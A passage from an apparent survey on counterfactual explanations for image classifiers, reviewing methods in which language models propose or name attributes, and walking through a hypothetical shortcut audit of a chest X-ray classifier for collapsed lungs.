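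### Language models that propose or name attributes

Language models can write the list of known attributes, but they might leave out the attribute that matters. They can also name the changes that a search has found, though the names can be wrong.

In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) generate the list of attributes with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. They give it a few sample images and prompt it for attributes arranged in groups, such as beards and types of beard. A diffusion model then adds each attribute to photographs, and the target classifier scores the results. To save time, the method tests subtypes only for the groups with the highest average scores, and keeps the subtypes that score higher than their group.

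The method found, for example, that an age classifier rated faces as older with a Balbo beard than with a full beard. But it can miss a subtype if the group as a whole has little effect. If reading glasses raise an age score and sunglasses lower it, the effect of "eyewear" may be close to zero, and the method would then test neither.

In one study, 35 people saw edited pictures of birds and chose which of four attributes had changed. They were right 88.4 percent of the time with the new method, 76.5 percent with StylEx and 53 percent with Grad-CAM heatmaps. However, only the participants who saw the new method's pictures also saw the name of the attribute, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method's edits were clearer. Another 50 people rated how well the edits left everything else unchanged, and the average was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces.

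For retinal scans, the method's list includes "glaucoma" and "cataract". These are diagnoses, and a cataract is in the lens, not the retina. If an edit called "glaucoma" changes the classifier's score, a doctor still has to look at the images to see which visible feature the edit changed.

After the search, Wang and colleagues use language models to name the changes it found. GPT-4 lists possible attributes, and CLIP compares each with the difference between the original and edited pictures. They tested this on three classifiers with planted biases. The planted attribute ranked first for two of them, "smiling" for a gender classifier and "lipstick" for a glasses classifier. For an age classifier, the planted fringe came second to brown hair. Brown hair may have been a real bias too, since 86 percent of the brown-haired people in CelebA have the label "young".

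CLIP's scores for similar names can be close. For a change in lipstick, "lipstick" scored 0.127, "full lips" 0.111 and "bleeding lips" 0.090. Some name is also always ranked first, even when none fits, so viewers need to be able to reject every suggestion.

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) explains a classifier that labels photographs "private" or "public". The method edits a photograph's embedding rather than the photograph itself. One model describes the photograph, and another reduces the description to tags such as "woman" or "licence". For each combination of up to three tags, the method subtracts a text direction e from the photograph's embedding x and runs the classifier on x − e. If the label changes from "private" to "public", those tags count as an explanation.

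The method found at least one such explanation for 99.4 percent of the private photographs in one collection and 92 percent in another. A separate tagging model confirmed about three-quarters of the tags. But a photograph with ten tags has 175 combinations of up to three, so the method has many chances to flip the answer. When Baia and Cavallaro tried 200 random changes to each embedding, the answer flipped at least once for 22 percent of the photographs in the first collection and 46 percent in the second. Counting only flips with at least 70 percent confidence reduced these figures to 3 and 26 percent. A flip is therefore weaker evidence in the second collection. The method also doesn't produce an edited picture that people could inspect to check an explanation.

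GIFT, the system by Zablocki and colleagues, searches for attributes that may affect a classifier and then tests them. It first edits images to change the classifier's answer, without using a list of attributes. A vision-language model describes the differences between each original image and its edited version, and a language model proposes attributes based on patterns in the descriptions. An image editor then adds or removes each proposed attribute in a validation set, and the system measures how often the classifier's answer changes.

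They tried this on 12 classifiers that each followed a hidden rule about coloured objects, such as "there is a yellow rubber object". The language model proposed two to six rules for each classifier, and the editing test ranked the true one first in 11 cases. The one failure was a classifier of red metal objects, for which the system proposed "red object" and "metal object". Combining the two gave the correct rule. When the vision-language model described each image separately instead of comparing the pairs, the system succeeded in only four of the 12 cases.

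On the driving classifier, GIFT found the planted bias, which involves traffic in the left lane. Editing that traffic had an average effect of 45 percent, second to 51 percent for dense traffic in general. Because a reasonable explanation ranks above the planted bias, a person still has to recognise that the left lane shouldn't matter.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole process to a language model that runs its own experiments. After reaching a conclusion, the agent generates new images, some that should score high and others that should score low if the conclusion is right. If the scores don't separate clearly, it revises the conclusion and tries again. In tests on 130 models with planted biases, this step made the agent's descriptions better at predicting the models' scores.

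The agent did much worse when either of two attributes was enough for a high score. It found both attributes in only one of five such models, compared with four of five when a high score required both. The researchers think it stopped looking after finding one. They also warn that the language model's expectations can limit which explanations it considers and lead to confirmation bias. A human auditor could make both mistakes too.

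### A combined audit of a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to audit a classifier that detects collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so many of the positive training scans show one. The auditor suspects that the classifier responds to the tube as well as the lung.

Before editing anything, the auditor divides the patients into three groups, one for training the generator, one for the search and one for confirmation, keeping all of a patient's scans in the same group. The auditor also sets 0.2 logits as the smallest average effect worth reporting, then checks the reconstructions. If they lose the tubes or the thin line at the edge of the lung, or shift the classifier's logit by 0.2 or more, the audit stops until a better generator is ready. Training the generator with the classifier, as StylEx does, may solve the problem.

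The auditor starts with the suspected shortcut, using about 20 scans with tubes to look for a style channel that controls the tubes. Tubes take different paths through the chest, so there may be no such channel. In that case the auditor switches to another editor, such as FiRe, the diffusion method that removed pacemakers from chest X-rays.

The edit must remove the tube without changing the lung. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a suitable check for edits to photographs. A segmentation network outlines the object, and the method widens the outline slightly and compares the share of pixels changed inside it with the share changed outside. If many pixels outside the tube's outline have changed, or a radiologist sees a difference in the lung, the auditor has to correct the edit before measuring its effect.

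Suppose removing the tubes from 200 other scans lowers the logit by 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√200 = 0.11, so the effect is more than eight standard errors from zero. The result needs no correction for multiple testing because the auditor stated one suspicion in advance and tested only that. The auditor should tell the developers immediately but continue the audit, because there may be other shortcuts. If the logit had barely changed, the auditor would check that the edit had removed the tubes before dropping the suspicion.

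The auditor next runs AttFind on 250 scans from the search group, leaving out channels that add or remove tubes, and keeps the ten candidates with the largest effects. If they all redraw the edge of the collapsed lung, the search has found only the trivial answer. The auditor can then freeze those channels, or use a network that outlines the lungs to limit the search to changes outside them. Freezing the channels is the better first attempt, because the second option would miss any shortcut inside the lungs. If no channel has an effect of at least 0.2 logits, the auditor ends the search and reports that it found nothing among the changes this generator can make.

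Radiologists then look at animations of the ten candidates without knowing how each affects the classifier, since that could influence what they see. A language model may suggest names, but the radiologists can reject them all. Suppose they agree that one channel moves the edge of the lung, another adds wires from a heart monitor, and a third makes the scan darker, as a change in exposure would. They can't agree on what a fourth changes, so it stays in the audit without a name, and the auditor can't say what the classifier is responding to in that channel.

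For each named attribute, the auditor gathers about 20 real scans that show it and runs the example-based search by Wu and colleagues. If the search ranks the original channel near the top, the name probably fits. If it points to a different channel, the name may be wrong or too broad, and the radiologists need to look at the animation again. This step turns an unknown attribute into a known one. The evidence that 20 examples are enough comes from images of faces, so the auditor may need more for scans.

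The last test uses 200 scans from the confirmation group and a threshold of 0.005 for each of the ten candidates. The results for the four described above might look like this:

| Candidate | Average change in logit | Standard deviation | Standard errors from zero | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the lung | 1.40 | 1.5 | 13.2 | below 0.001 |
| Monitor wires | 0.35 | 1.0 | 4.9 | below 0.001 |
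| Darker scan | 0.12 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Unnamed channel | 0.03 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.03 |

The edge of the lung is a real sign of the condition, so its large effect is reassuring. The monitor wires are a second shortcut. The unnamed channel would have passed an uncorrected 5 percent test, but it fails the corrected test, and its effect is far too small to matter.

The result for darker scans is inconclusive. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.26 logits, so the true effect could be zero or exceed the 0.2 logits the auditor cares about. Settling this would require testing a larger group of new patients.

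The auditor should repeat the wire edit with a different generator before reporting its effect. If the effect disappears, a side effect of the first generator probably caused it, and the radiologists should compare the two sets of images. Comparing real scans with and without wires is less decisive, because patients on heart monitors are often sicker in other ways.

The auditor then searches again with both tubes and wires held fixed, because when either of two shortcuts is enough for the classifier, one can mask the effect of the other. Each new round of candidates must be confirmed on new patients. The auditor stops when a round confirms no new shortcut or when no unseen patients are left to test on.
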